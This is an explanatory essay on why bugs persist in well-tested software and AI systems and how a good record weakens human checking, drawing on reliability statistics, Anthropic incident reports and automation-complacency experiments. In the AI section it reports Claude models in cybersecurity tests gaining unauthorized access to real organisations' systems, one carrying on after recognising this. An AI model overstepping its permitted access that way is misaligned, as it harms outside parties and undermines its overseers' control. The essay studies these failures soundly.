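# Software Bugs and Over-Reliance on Trusted AI and Automation

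## The argument, its premises and its terms

Over-reliance on trusted software is a problem in software engineering and in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. When a program works well for years, people come to trust it, check its output less often and give it more important work. A mistake in it can then do more damage than the same mistake in a program nobody trusted. Engineers have worried about this with banking software, radiation machines and autopilots, and some researchers now have the same worry about AI systems.

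The programmer Mike Wolfe describes a bug he introduced himself in *The Software Reliability Paradox*, a post on his blog No Longer Set. He had written an application for a community bank that calculated accrued interest on securities of $1 million or more. While reworking the code to handle an unusual case, he made a logic error that affected some of the securities. A monthly reconciliation by hand should have exposed it, but this was a low priority, especially since it had turned up nothing for years. By the time someone checked the figures, the bank had over-reported its interest income by $86,000.

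Wolfe estimates that if his software had been less reliable before the error, the client would have caught it sooner and the mistake would have been $7,000 instead of $86,000. He does not show how he reached the lower figure, but $86,000 spread evenly over twelve months is about $7,200 a month, so $7,000 would fit a year-long error that the first monthly check could have stopped. Both figures measure misstated income, and Wolfe does not report that anyone lost the money.

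The bug was new. The good record belonged to the code before Wolfe changed it, but the bank extended its trust to the altered version. The reconciliation also seems to have been a low priority for other reasons, and the years of clean results made it a lower one still.

Wolfe generalizes from this and other cases to what he calls the software reliability paradox. As software becomes more reliable, he writes, "the degree of harm it has the potential to create" grows. Users begin to take the program for granted, then stop questioning it, and may end up assuming that any odd result comes from their own faulty thinking. Wolfe adds that reliable software is *less* likely to cause harm than unreliable software; his claim concerns the size of the harm when it does occur. His later *When Reliable Software Goes Bad* (2023) applies the paradox to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave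 patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

### Three premises and two conclusions

Put more formally, the argument has three premises.

1. Bugs remain in software that works well.
2. A good record raises reliance.
3. Reliance weakens the checks that would catch a failure, and it puts more at stake.

One half of premise 3 can hold without the other. At the bank, a check lapsed while the program went on doing the same job. Wolfe's example of higher stakes is the outage of 19 July 2024, which he discusses in No Longer Set's *CrowdStrike and Delta*. Customers of the security company CrowdStrike let it automatically send their Windows machines updates to drivers, the low-level software on which the operating system depends. A bug in a driver can stop a machine from starting, and staff must then repair the machines one by one. The chief executive of Delta Air Lines put the cost to his airline at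 $500 million. In Wolfe's account, CrowdStrike had spent more than a decade earning that access. That may be so, but he infers why customers granted the access from the fact that they granted it. Security software needs quick updates whatever its record, and customers might have accepted the same arrangement from a younger vendor.

Wolfe also cites the Russian attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion software many organisations used to manage their networks. The attackers got in through Orion's automatic updates and had access to victims' systems for months, partly because they took care to keep the product working normally. The example supports premises 2 and 3, but it has no bearing on premise 1 because the attack did not require a programming mistake.

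The premises can be used to argue for two conclusions. The *limited conclusion* is that a given failure does more harm in a trusted system than in a distrusted one. The *strong conclusion* is that total expected harm rises as the system becomes more reliable. The limited conclusion can be true even if the strong one is false. Suppose a distrusted version of Wolfe's program made one $7,000 error every year, and the trusted version made one $86,000 error every twenty years. Each error in the trusted version would be about twelve times as large, but the bank would still be better off with that version because its errors would average $4,300 a year instead of $7,000.

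The strong conclusion also requires that harm per failure increase faster than the failure rate falls, which the three premises don't establish. Wolfe's caveat neither establishes this nor rules it out, because it concerns only how likely harm is. Read with the caveat, his paradox commits him only to the limited conclusion.

### The terms

A *bug* is a mistake in code, configuration or a training process that can make a system behave wrongly. Wolfe's faulty interest calculation is an example. A *failure* is an occasion on which a system does the wrong thing, such as a month in which the program reported too much income. A bug may sit in a program for a long time without producing a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls such a fault dormant, and active once it causes an error. A *residual bug* is one that is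 still present after testing and release and that nobody knows about.

Some failures come not from bugs but from *known limits*, which are situations that the designers know the system does not handle and leave to the user. Car brakes, for example, need a certain distance to stop the car, and the driver is responsible for keeping that distance. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson describes a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. She would not say that the brakes failed, because she defines failure relative to what designers required of the component. A broader sense of "failure" that includes known limits is more useful for questions about reliance, because someone who counted on a system to handle a situation is no better off for learning that its designers never meant it to. The cause still matters for the remedy, since programmers can remove a bug by correcting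 the code, but a known limit stays until someone redesigns the system or keeps people from using it in that situation.

*Reliability* is how rarely a system fails in a given use. A payroll program that makes one mistake in ten years is very reliable, whether it underpays someone by a cent or by a month's wages. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm, and it depends on the machine, people and safeguards together. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that is reliable because it makes its product without interruption, but unsafe because it releases toxic material into the neighbourhood.

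She also describes a physical analogue of Wolfe's paradox. If engineers strengthen a pressure tank, it will burst less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside will be higher and the damage may be worse. Unlike the tank's extra damage, which follows from physics, the extra damage from software comes from what people do once they trust the program, and they can act differently.

*Trust* is a person's belief that a system will perform well, such as a driver's confidence that the navigation system will give the right route. *Reliance* is what a person or organisation does that depends on the system, as when the driver leaves the map at home. People usually rely more on systems they trust more. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a research review, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and conclude that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine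 it.

*Over-reliance* means relying on a system more than its actual reliability and the stakes justify. A treasurer who stops checking a program that errs about once a year is over-relying on it if one error in the account could ruin the firm. Avižienis and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb that expresses the same idea, that a system should be dependable enough for the dependence people place on it. A bad outcome does not prove over-reliance. If a check is expensive, the sums are small and the program hardly ever errs, skipping the check may be reasonable, even in a month when an error occurs. People can also rely on a system too little. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

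### Two hard cases

Some systems fail often and do no harm. Wolfe imagines a doctoral student whose adviser insists on a home-made word processor that crashes three times before the student has finished a page. The student saves a copy every ten minutes and keeps all the text in a plain file, so can't lose much. The student has little trust in the program, and the crashes are harmless because the student relies on it so little. Another student who kept the only copy of a thesis in the same program could lose months of work. Crashes are also more obvious to the user than a wrong interest figure, which helps limit the harm.

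A lift that stops at the nearest floor whenever a sensor reading looks doubtful can fail often without causing harm. This is because its designers arranged for failures to end in a safe state, not because its passengers are cautious. Engineers call this fail-safe design. A passenger can have a low opinion of the lift's performance and ride it every day without over-relying on it, since a failure delays them by only a few minutes. Judging reliance by the failure rate alone would wrongly suggest that the passenger relies on the lift too much.

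The harder case is the user who distrusts a system but has no time to check it. For example, a pharmacist may have a poor opinion of the program that screens prescriptions for dangerous combinations, but with three hundred prescriptions to clear by noon, she relies on it almost completely and passes whatever it passes.

Lee and See's framework can account for the pharmacist. It draws on social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances permit. Workload and lack of time can prevent people from acting on their intentions. In Lee and See's example, operators trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. The pharmacist, by contrast, has no time to check a program she does not trust, so she relies on it anyway. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence",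 which would make her a trusting user because she accepts her dependence on the program. That definition suits engineers who need to describe how one component depends on another. Applied to people, it does not distinguish a user who needs better information about the program from one who needs fewer prescriptions or a colleague.

The pharmacist's case also complicates premise 2. A program's good record can increase reliance on it without changing what its users think of it. A manager who sees that the checks never find anything may cut the hours set aside for them, and the remaining staff then have to rely on the program. Wolfe's account does not show whether reconciliation was neglected for this reason or because users' attitudes had changed.

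### The argument applied to AI

Researchers have applied parts of this argument to AI and other autonomous systems, and the human factors researcher Mica Endsley comes closest to applying all of it. In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) expects that as designers give a system more autonomy and it becomes more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it will have less situation awareness, meaning less grasp of what the system is doing and what is going on around it. This makes them less likely to be able to take over when they have to. She calls this the automation conundrum. In her slides on *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, she attributes the loss of awareness to trust and slack monitoring, but also to changes in the information operators receive and to the passivity of watching rather than doing. On her account, then, better calibrated trust would remove only part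 of the problem. Her conundrum covers the weakening of checks but not the raising of stakes.

Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, put programming errors first among five classes of near-term risk. The others are cyberattacks, systems that carry out instructions too literally, the sharing of control between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth. They tie these risks to society's growing reliance on autonomous and semi-autonomous systems for high-stakes decisions, which is close to the second half of premise 3, but they do not claim that reliability itself makes failures worse. They cite autopilots as an example of carefully tested software that AI developers should imitate, and later discuss airline accidents in which pilots misunderstood the situation as they took over from the automation. They note that a human operator who has not been paying very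 close attention will lack a detailed picture of what is happening. However, they treat programming errors and operator inattention as separate risks and never suggest that good testing might contribute to the inattention.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) starts from a different premise, that safety arises from a model together with its users, the people it affects and the institutions around it. He applies seven lessons from Leveson's work to AI and argues that nobody can make an AI system safe through choices about the model or algorithm alone. In his example of predictive policing, developers may correct a model's outputs for bias, but police officers who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily will go on making more arrests there when they use it, and the records of those arrests may train the next model.

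Dobbe reports the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's finding that organisations' defences against accidents tend to decay, especially under pressure to cut costs. This is a rival explanation for much of what premise 3 attributes to reliance. A bank that wants to save staff time may neglect its reconciliations even if it doesn't much trust the software, so anyone who blames trust for a missed check has to rule out cost-cutting.

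The other lesson is that premise 1 may be too narrow, because it covers only bugs. Dobbe quotes Leveson's judgement that nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the preceding twenty years came from "requirements flaws, not coding errors". Leveson's standard illustration is the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which engineers expected of such legs. The programmers had been told that these signals would mean the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut down the engines too early. The code did what its specification required. If Leveson is right, a search for coding errors would miss most of the flaws that remain in well-tested software. The rest of the argument still holds, since a lapsed check will miss a failure whatever its source. The correction may matter more for AI than it did for spacecraft, because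 Dobbe finds that developers of high-stakes AI systems often have no principled way of working out the safety requirements, which leaves testers with little to compare the system's behaviour against.

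## Why bugs remain in software and AI systems that have worked well

Wolfe's client neglected its reconciliation partly because years of checks had found nothing wrong. If the bank had checked every month for five years, it would have had sixty clean results. A program that fails at random in one month out of twenty has almost a 5% chance of producing sixty clean months in a row. The bank could therefore have been fairly sure that its program did not fail several times a year, but much less sure that it did not fail once every two or three years.

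### What a clean record can rule out

Statisticians generalize this calculation as the *rule of three*. Suppose a program fails on each trial with probability p, and one trial has no effect on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

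p ≈ 3/n

After n failure-free trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but these trials alone can't establish that.

The rule applies to hours of operation as well as to trials. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or 340 years with a thousand copies running side by side.

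The billion-hour figure comes from civil aviation. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole working life of all the aircraft of one type. Engineers usually translate this into a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000, *Software Reliability and Dependability*). Many systems need much less reliability. Some nuclear protection systems, which act only when a reactor gets into a dangerous state, must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. By Littlewood and Strigini's figures, 46,000 representative demands without a failure would establish this with 99% confidence. (At 99%, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.) A test of that length is feasible, so a clean record can be good evidence against fairly common failures, but it is poor evidence against very rare ones, which still matter if a single failure could bring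 down an airliner.

Software does not wear out as hardware does, and Littlewood and Strigini attribute all its unreliability to design faults. A program does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state, but its failures can still be described with probability because nobody knows which inputs it will receive next. Nobody knows which of those inputs would trigger a fault either, since a known fault could be fixed. A bug that needs a rare combination of inputs may stay dormant for years.

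The calculation also holds only if future use resembles the test. A bridge that carries ten tonnes will carry nine, but a program that handles the number 10 correctly may fail at 9. Littlewood and Strigini warn that failure-free operation in one setting usually can't support a claim about another, even a similar one. Changing the program raises the same problem, because a repair may not work or may add a new fault. The British nuclear industry therefore treats a changed program as a new one, and the operator must show its reliability from scratch. By that standard, the bank's good record from before Wolfe reworked the interest calculation couldn't be used to show that the new version was reliable.

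*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a rough estimate of how long a system will keep working. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has about a 50–50 chance of running for another n hours without failing. One way to get this figure is to assume that all failure rates were equally likely before the system was tested. After n hours without failure, the chance of m more is then n/(n + m), which is one half when m equals n. On this estimate, a program that has run for ten years without failing has about even odds of running for ten more. That is a good reason to keep using it, but not enough to justify relying on it where a failure could kill people.

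### Ways around the limits of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center asked whether engineers could avoid the long tests needed to measure the reliability of software for aircraft, reactors and industrial plants. They began with a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait over a million years for a single failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

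Extrapolating from debugging does not make the testing short enough to be practical. Testers run a program until it fails, repair it and start again, and a *reliability growth model* projects the improvement forward. In one program that Butler and Finelli took from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six recorded stages. They fitted a trend line and found that the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs. However, each bug is harder to find than the one before, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.) The trend may also not continue through all 23 repairs.

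Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the bugs left in a well-tested program tend to be the hardest to find by testing. Some of these may do more damage than the bugs already found.

Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and have the system act on the majority's answer. The idea comes from hardware, where engineers install spare components so that one can fail safely. The system fails only if two versions are wrong together. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, any given pair fails together once in a trillion runs. With three pairs, the system fails about three times in a trillion. At one run a second, the chance of a failure within an hour is roughly one in 100 million, which is too low to demonstrate by testing the whole system.

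The result depends entirely on failures being independent. If they are not, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of failure within the hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Electrical isolation gives engineers a reason to expect hardware failures to be independent, but programming errors come from human reasoning, and people who work separately may still make mistakes on the same hard part of a specification. In the best-known test of the assumption, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

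Those versions were much less reliable than flight software, so better ones might behave differently. Although an experiment can show that versions don't fail independently, it can't show that very reliable ones do. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A hundred-year test would most likely show no joint failures, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would overrate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

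Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely, if testers can run those inputs quickly enough to make the test manageable. For a system that receives one input a day, the test would take about 16 months at a tenth of a second per input. Flight control needs ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not apply.

None of this rules out very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite a tentative analysis of American aviation records, which estimated that avionics systems whose failures had prompted official safety directives failed once every 10 million to 100 million hours. These programs had passed certification and still contained bugs, as premise 1 predicts, but they failed very rarely. However, this evidence became available only after the systems had been in use for a very long time, and regulators need it before the systems carry passengers.

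Self-driving cars face the same problem with a less demanding target. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Google's test fleet covered 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

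That is the minimum, because it assumes the cars kill nobody. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, enough to observe about 96 deaths. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles can provide useful evidence about them. Kalra and Paddock also note that the better the cars become, the harder it is to measure how good they are. A developer would also want to improve the software during those years, and after each improvement it would be unclear whether the earlier miles still counted.

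Airliners fly with software that nobody tested for a billion hours, and their safety record is good. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that aircraft certification relies on understanding as well as testing. Engineers list the hazards, derive requirements from them, and show step by step that the design and the code meet those requirements. If this work gives them high confidence that the software contains no dangerous fault, n hours without a failure can support a prediction of about 10n more, instead of n. When only a few aircraft are in service, engineers may need to predict only 100,000 hours of safe operation for the first year, which 10,000 hours of testing can support. The first year's experience then supports a prediction for the second.

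This is a good reply to the claim that high reliability can never be justified, but it replaces most of the impossible test with a judgement about the quality of the engineering. Littlewood and Strigini found little evidence of how much good development practice improves reliability. The reply also depends on a nearly complete understanding of how the critical parts work. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, where engineers develop the behaviour by trial during training and can't work it out from the millions or billions of resulting numbers. For a learned component, engineers may have little evidence of reliability beyond its past performance.

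### Formal proof

Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program has certain properties. A proof covers every possible input, including rare ones that testing would take centuries to reach. If someone has proved that a program never divides by zero, the rule of three no longer matters for that failure. Mathematical proof is the best objection to premise 1, and it may succeed for some small, carefully specified components.

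A proof shows that a program matches a written specification, but the specification may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish verification, which compares a program with its specification and can in principle be perfectly accurate, from validation, which checks whether the requirements would keep the system safe in its environment. They say the assumptions about the environment are often the most difficult and error-prone part of the job. The Mars Polar Lander's software met its specification but shut down the engines too early, so a proof of correctness would not have caught the error.

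A proof about source code also doesn't cover the compiler that translates it, the hardware that runs it or the settings an operator chooses, unless someone proves those correct too. Some programs are too complex for the analysis tools. Analysts used one such tool to examine the safety software of the Sizewell nuclear reactor in Britain. Littlewood and Strigini call this probably the largest analysis ever done with that tool, but the tool could not handle parts of the program. The analysts also found some problems, which they judged to have no bearing on safety. In the end, experts had to decide informally how much confidence the analysis justified.

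Proof therefore weakens premise 1 for certain parts of a system and certain kinds of bug, but the premise still holds for a whole system whose users may change its settings or purpose.

### Bugs in AI systems

A chatbot or AI agent consists of a trained model and a lot of ordinary software around it. A bug may be in the code that serves the model to users, in the training process or in a configuration. The model may also have learned to behave badly even though no one made an identifiable mistake.

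Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the code that serves its Claude language models. Many users complained between August and early September 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse, and the company eventually found the bugs.

One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally misrouted more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. It affected some users much more than others because the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same wrong server.

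Another bug corrupted the output. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, and then picking one. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a piece of code might contain an obvious syntax error.

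The remaining bug is the clearest example of premise 1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that their code sometimes dropped the most probable token on one type of chip, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the fault to a mismatch in numerical precision, rewrote the code, and removed the workaround, reasonably believing they no longer needed it. Removing it exposed a different bug, in the compiler, which the workaround had hidden for about eight months while the code seemed more reliable than it was. The compiler bug made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong results, though only for certain models and certain numbers of requests handled together. Whether it appeared could even depend on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

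Anthropic gives several reasons why it took so long to notice the bugs. Early complaints looked like the normal variation in user feedback. The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and privacy rules restricted which conversations engineers could read. The company's tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A model that recovers this way can still score well on a test of finished answers despite an underlying bug.

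The episode supports premise 1 but has little bearing on the other premises. Trust in Claude doesn't seem to have kept users from noticing the faulty answers, since their complaints prompted the investigation. Anthropic does not report what harm, if any, those answers did.

The standard example of a training bug dates from 2019, when language models were far less capable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) asked people to compare pieces of text and used their choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate a text. They then trained a language model to produce text that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from ordinary language.

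While reorganizing the code, someone reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text people would rate lowest. Normally this would have produced gibberish, which is easy to spot, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. The raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

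Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a device like the cord Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line would have let any rater halt the training. Their bug was obvious once they looked, but one that rewarded slightly the wrong thing could have produced a model that seemed fine. They had similar trouble noticing drops in the quality of their raters' work, which they often did not detect until training was over, or well after.

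Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a more recent example, which involved configuration. The company had tested its models' hacking abilities in environments that it believed had no internet connection, but they were connected because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that provided them. In six runs, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic found the incidents only in July, when a similar one at OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 runs.

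Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read a thousand of these runs at random would have had only a 4% chance of finding one of the six. A long record of harmless results was weak evidence that the environment was closed. Trying to reach the internet from inside it before the tests began would have been far easier than reading runs, and could have shown whether it was closed. Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

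Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. But Anthropic is judging its own product, and the configuration does not explain everything, because one of the models carried on after recognizing that it had reached a real system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately given it access to. A misconfiguration may give a model the opportunity to do harm, but whether the model does harm also depends on what it has learned.

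Learned behaviour can go wrong even when the code works as intended. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined preference models, which do the same job as the reward model of 2019 and also serve as automatic judges of AI output. The study measured how superficial features of an answer, such as wordiness, correlated with the preferences of these models and of people. The average correlation was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. The models had learned the bias from patterns in their training data, so a programmer would find no error in the code.

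Learned behaviour can also spread beyond what the training covered. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on 1,000 pairs of medical answers learned to prefer the harmful answer in medical cases, and then also preferred it in 97% of legal cases and 83% of financial cases, but only 55% of relationship advice cases. Ordinary language models trained on the same pairs shifted much less, and those in one family never came to prefer the harmful answers in any subject. Because the training pairs themselves taught the harmful preference, the result shows how far such a preference can spread, not how often developers introduce one by accident. A developer who tested such a reward model only on the subject of its training data would miss the harmful preference in other subjects.

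### Whether "bug" is the right word

Some writers on AI safety think that people should stop calling such things bugs. The word leads people to expect, as with ordinary software, that a failure comes from a mistake in some line of code, which a competent programmer can find and permanently fix. Wolfe's interest calculation met these expectations, but a model's preference for wordy answers meets none of them, because it comes from the combined effect of a vast number of examples on a vast number of internal values. Developers can retrain the model and test it again, but the behaviour may still appear in response to prompts they did not try. People who hear that an AI system has a bug may therefore expect a quick fix that the company cannot provide.

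An ordinary bug is usually either fixed or not, but retraining can reduce a model's bias without eliminating it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, retraining with extra examples designed to correct the bias lowered the models' average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, a reduction of about a sixth.

The objection is right about learned behaviour but not about AI systems in general. The compiler fault and the reversed sign were ordinary bugs that engineers could find and correct. It makes sense to keep the word "bug" for faults like these and to treat learned behaviour as a separate source of failures.

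However, if learned behaviour is harder to locate and remove than a coding error, premise 1 is stronger. The argument about over-reliance depends only on the claim that a system that works well can still fail in ways nobody knows about. Developers who can't inspect a model for faults have to find them by observing its behaviour, so the rule of three applies. Many AI products also vary their answers at random, so developers have to test even a single prompt repeatedly. A hundred good answers to the same question are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%.

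This reply requires the broader reading of premise 1 that Leveson's work on faulty requirements suggested, in which "bugs" means all unknown ways of failing. This reading makes the premise easier to defend but less useful as a guide to what to do, since correcting code, rewriting a specification and retraining a model are very different jobs. Retraining may have an advantage over patching because it can make many kinds of failure rarer at once, including some that nobody had listed, but it is hard to show that retraining has removed a particular one.

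### Failures that look like good work

A crash is easy to notice, but a language model's wrong answers can be as confidently worded and grammatical as its right ones, so a user may count a failure as a success.

Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, and checked 30 of each model's summaries from each source against the originals. The model with no special training was accurate on only 6 of the 30 news articles and 6 of the 30 Reddit posts. A model trained on human-written summaries was accurate on 19 of the news articles and 8 of the Reddit posts, and its mistakes included swapping people's names. Ziegler and colleagues describe the output of these models as "natural, plausible-looking summaries that are often lies". A sentence with swapped names reads as well as a correct one, so a reader needs the original article to catch the mistake.

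The model trained on human ratings did much better, with 29 and 26 accurate summaries out of 30, but mostly by copying whole sentences, when the researchers had wanted real summaries. Raters preferred its news summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, and its Reddit summaries 96% of the time. The researchers pointed out that copying is very easy to check, so raters could work quickly by looking mainly for it. This shortcut happened to favour accuracy. If raters instead treat length or polish as a sign of quality, the same kind of training can produce answers that look better than they are.

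Language models have improved enormously since 2019, so these error rates are not a guide to current ones. But a fluent mistake is still hard to see without checking it against something else, so a good record may include failures that nobody noticed. Butler and Finelli pointed out that testers have to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing the answer. The rule of three assumes that they have checked every answer. If users notice only one failure in ten, n answers without a noticed failure put the upper bound on the true failure rate at about 30/n, not 3/n. Ten thousand answers without a noticed failure would be compatible with about one wrong answer in 330, although the user might suppose that the worst case was one in 3,300.

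## How reliable automation lowers people's attention

People tend to notice more of a system's failures when they watch it more closely. Premise 2 and part of premise 3 predict that they will watch it less closely when it has a good record. Psychologists have tested this in the laboratory because they can decide when the automation fails and record who notices. Most of these tests used simulated aircraft controls.

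*Automation complacency* is monitoring an automated system so little that people notice its failures late or not at all. For example, the automatic controller that keeps a boiler's water level steady stops responding. The gauge shows the level falling, but the operator is filling in a report and doesn't look at the gauge for fifteen minutes. *Automation bias* is relying on an automated aid's output instead of looking for information and weighing it oneself. For example, a patient's chart is open on a doctor's desk and shows that the dose a program recommends is too high, but the doctor gives the recommendation more weight than the chart and orders that dose.

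Complacency and automation bias can be hard to separate. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes how the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues divided automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the aid gave no warning. If the boiler operator had been waiting for an alarm that never sounded, the mistake would count as an error of omission as well as complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to both.

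### Steady and changing reliability

The best-known experiments are in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, they had three tasks at once. They kept a marker on a target and managed the fuel by hand, while the automation was meant to catch malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. Participants had to step in whenever it missed one.

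Reliability here meant the share of malfunctions that the automation caught. It stayed constant at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some participants, and switched between these two levels every ten minutes for the others. Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose automation had changing reliability detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

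Average reliability was about 72% under both arrangements, if equal numbers of people worked at the two constant levels, so the automation missed about 28% of malfunctions. When its reliability was constant, people caught a third of the malfunctions it missed, which left roughly 19% of all malfunctions undetected, compared with about 5% when its reliability kept changing.

Parasuraman and colleagues also gave people the monitoring task by itself. These people detected nearly every failure, regardless of how reliable the automation was, so the failures were easy enough to see when people had nothing else to do.

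The experiment only partly supports premise 2. The 33% figure covers everyone whose automation had constant reliability, including people whose automation missed almost half the malfunctions, so it is better evidence that *steady* performance lowers attention than that *good* performance does. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a 2019 paper that developed a questionnaire on the subject, cites an experiment that varied the level of reliability. People detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, as premise 2 predicts. But even with very unreliable automation, they detected fewer than people who did the task by hand, so handing over a task seems to reduce attention somewhat, however reliable the automation is.

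### A single failure

In the 1993 experiment, even the better automation missed one malfunction in eight. A residual bug in good software may cause only one failure in years, so a test in which the automation fails once is closer to that situation. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) describes such a test. Some people had a simple monitoring task, some had a complex one, and some had the complex one plus other tasks.

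More people caught the failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten when they did the simple task, or the complex task alongside other tasks. When the complex task was their only one, they did equally well in both periods.

The decline on the simple task suggests that competition from other work is only part of the explanation. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who watch for rare signals notice fewer of them as time passes. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a 2017 review, cites several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours. This happens even when trust in a machine is not involved, as when a guard watches an empty car park on a screen. An operator who misses a failure late in a quiet shift may therefore just be bored, and distrusting the system might not have helped.

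The result from simulated driving is less clear. *Automatisch rijden*, a set of lecture slides by De Waard on automated driving, summarizes an experiment he and three colleagues published in 1999. Twenty people drove in a simulator, sometimes by hand and sometimes in a car that controlled its own speed and kept its place in a line of automated vehicles. In one ride the system failed and the drivers had to take over the speed control to avoid coming within ten centimetres of another vehicle, but half of them never responded.

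Participants were less physiologically aroused and reported less mental effort during automated driving, so they may well have been paying less attention. But they also rated the ride with the failure as the riskiest, which suggests that at least some of them saw the danger. Some of the drivers who did nothing may have noticed it but expected the car to brake in time. The experiment also did not compare a reliable system with an unreliable one, so it shows that people in a passive role often fail to take over, but not that the system's good record was the reason.

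### Experienced operators

Most of these participants had no professional experience of the task, but Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified air traffic controllers. In a simulation, a decision aid warned them of conflicts, in which two aircraft were on course to come too close to each other. When the aid worked properly, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and the controllers were worse at detecting one particular conflict with the aid than without it.

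Parasuraman and Manzey report that, according to eye-movement data, the controllers who missed the conflict had also looked less at the radar display, which showed the aircraft themselves. The misses alone would not have revealed this, because a missed conflict could have many causes, such as a hard traffic pattern or a slow decision.

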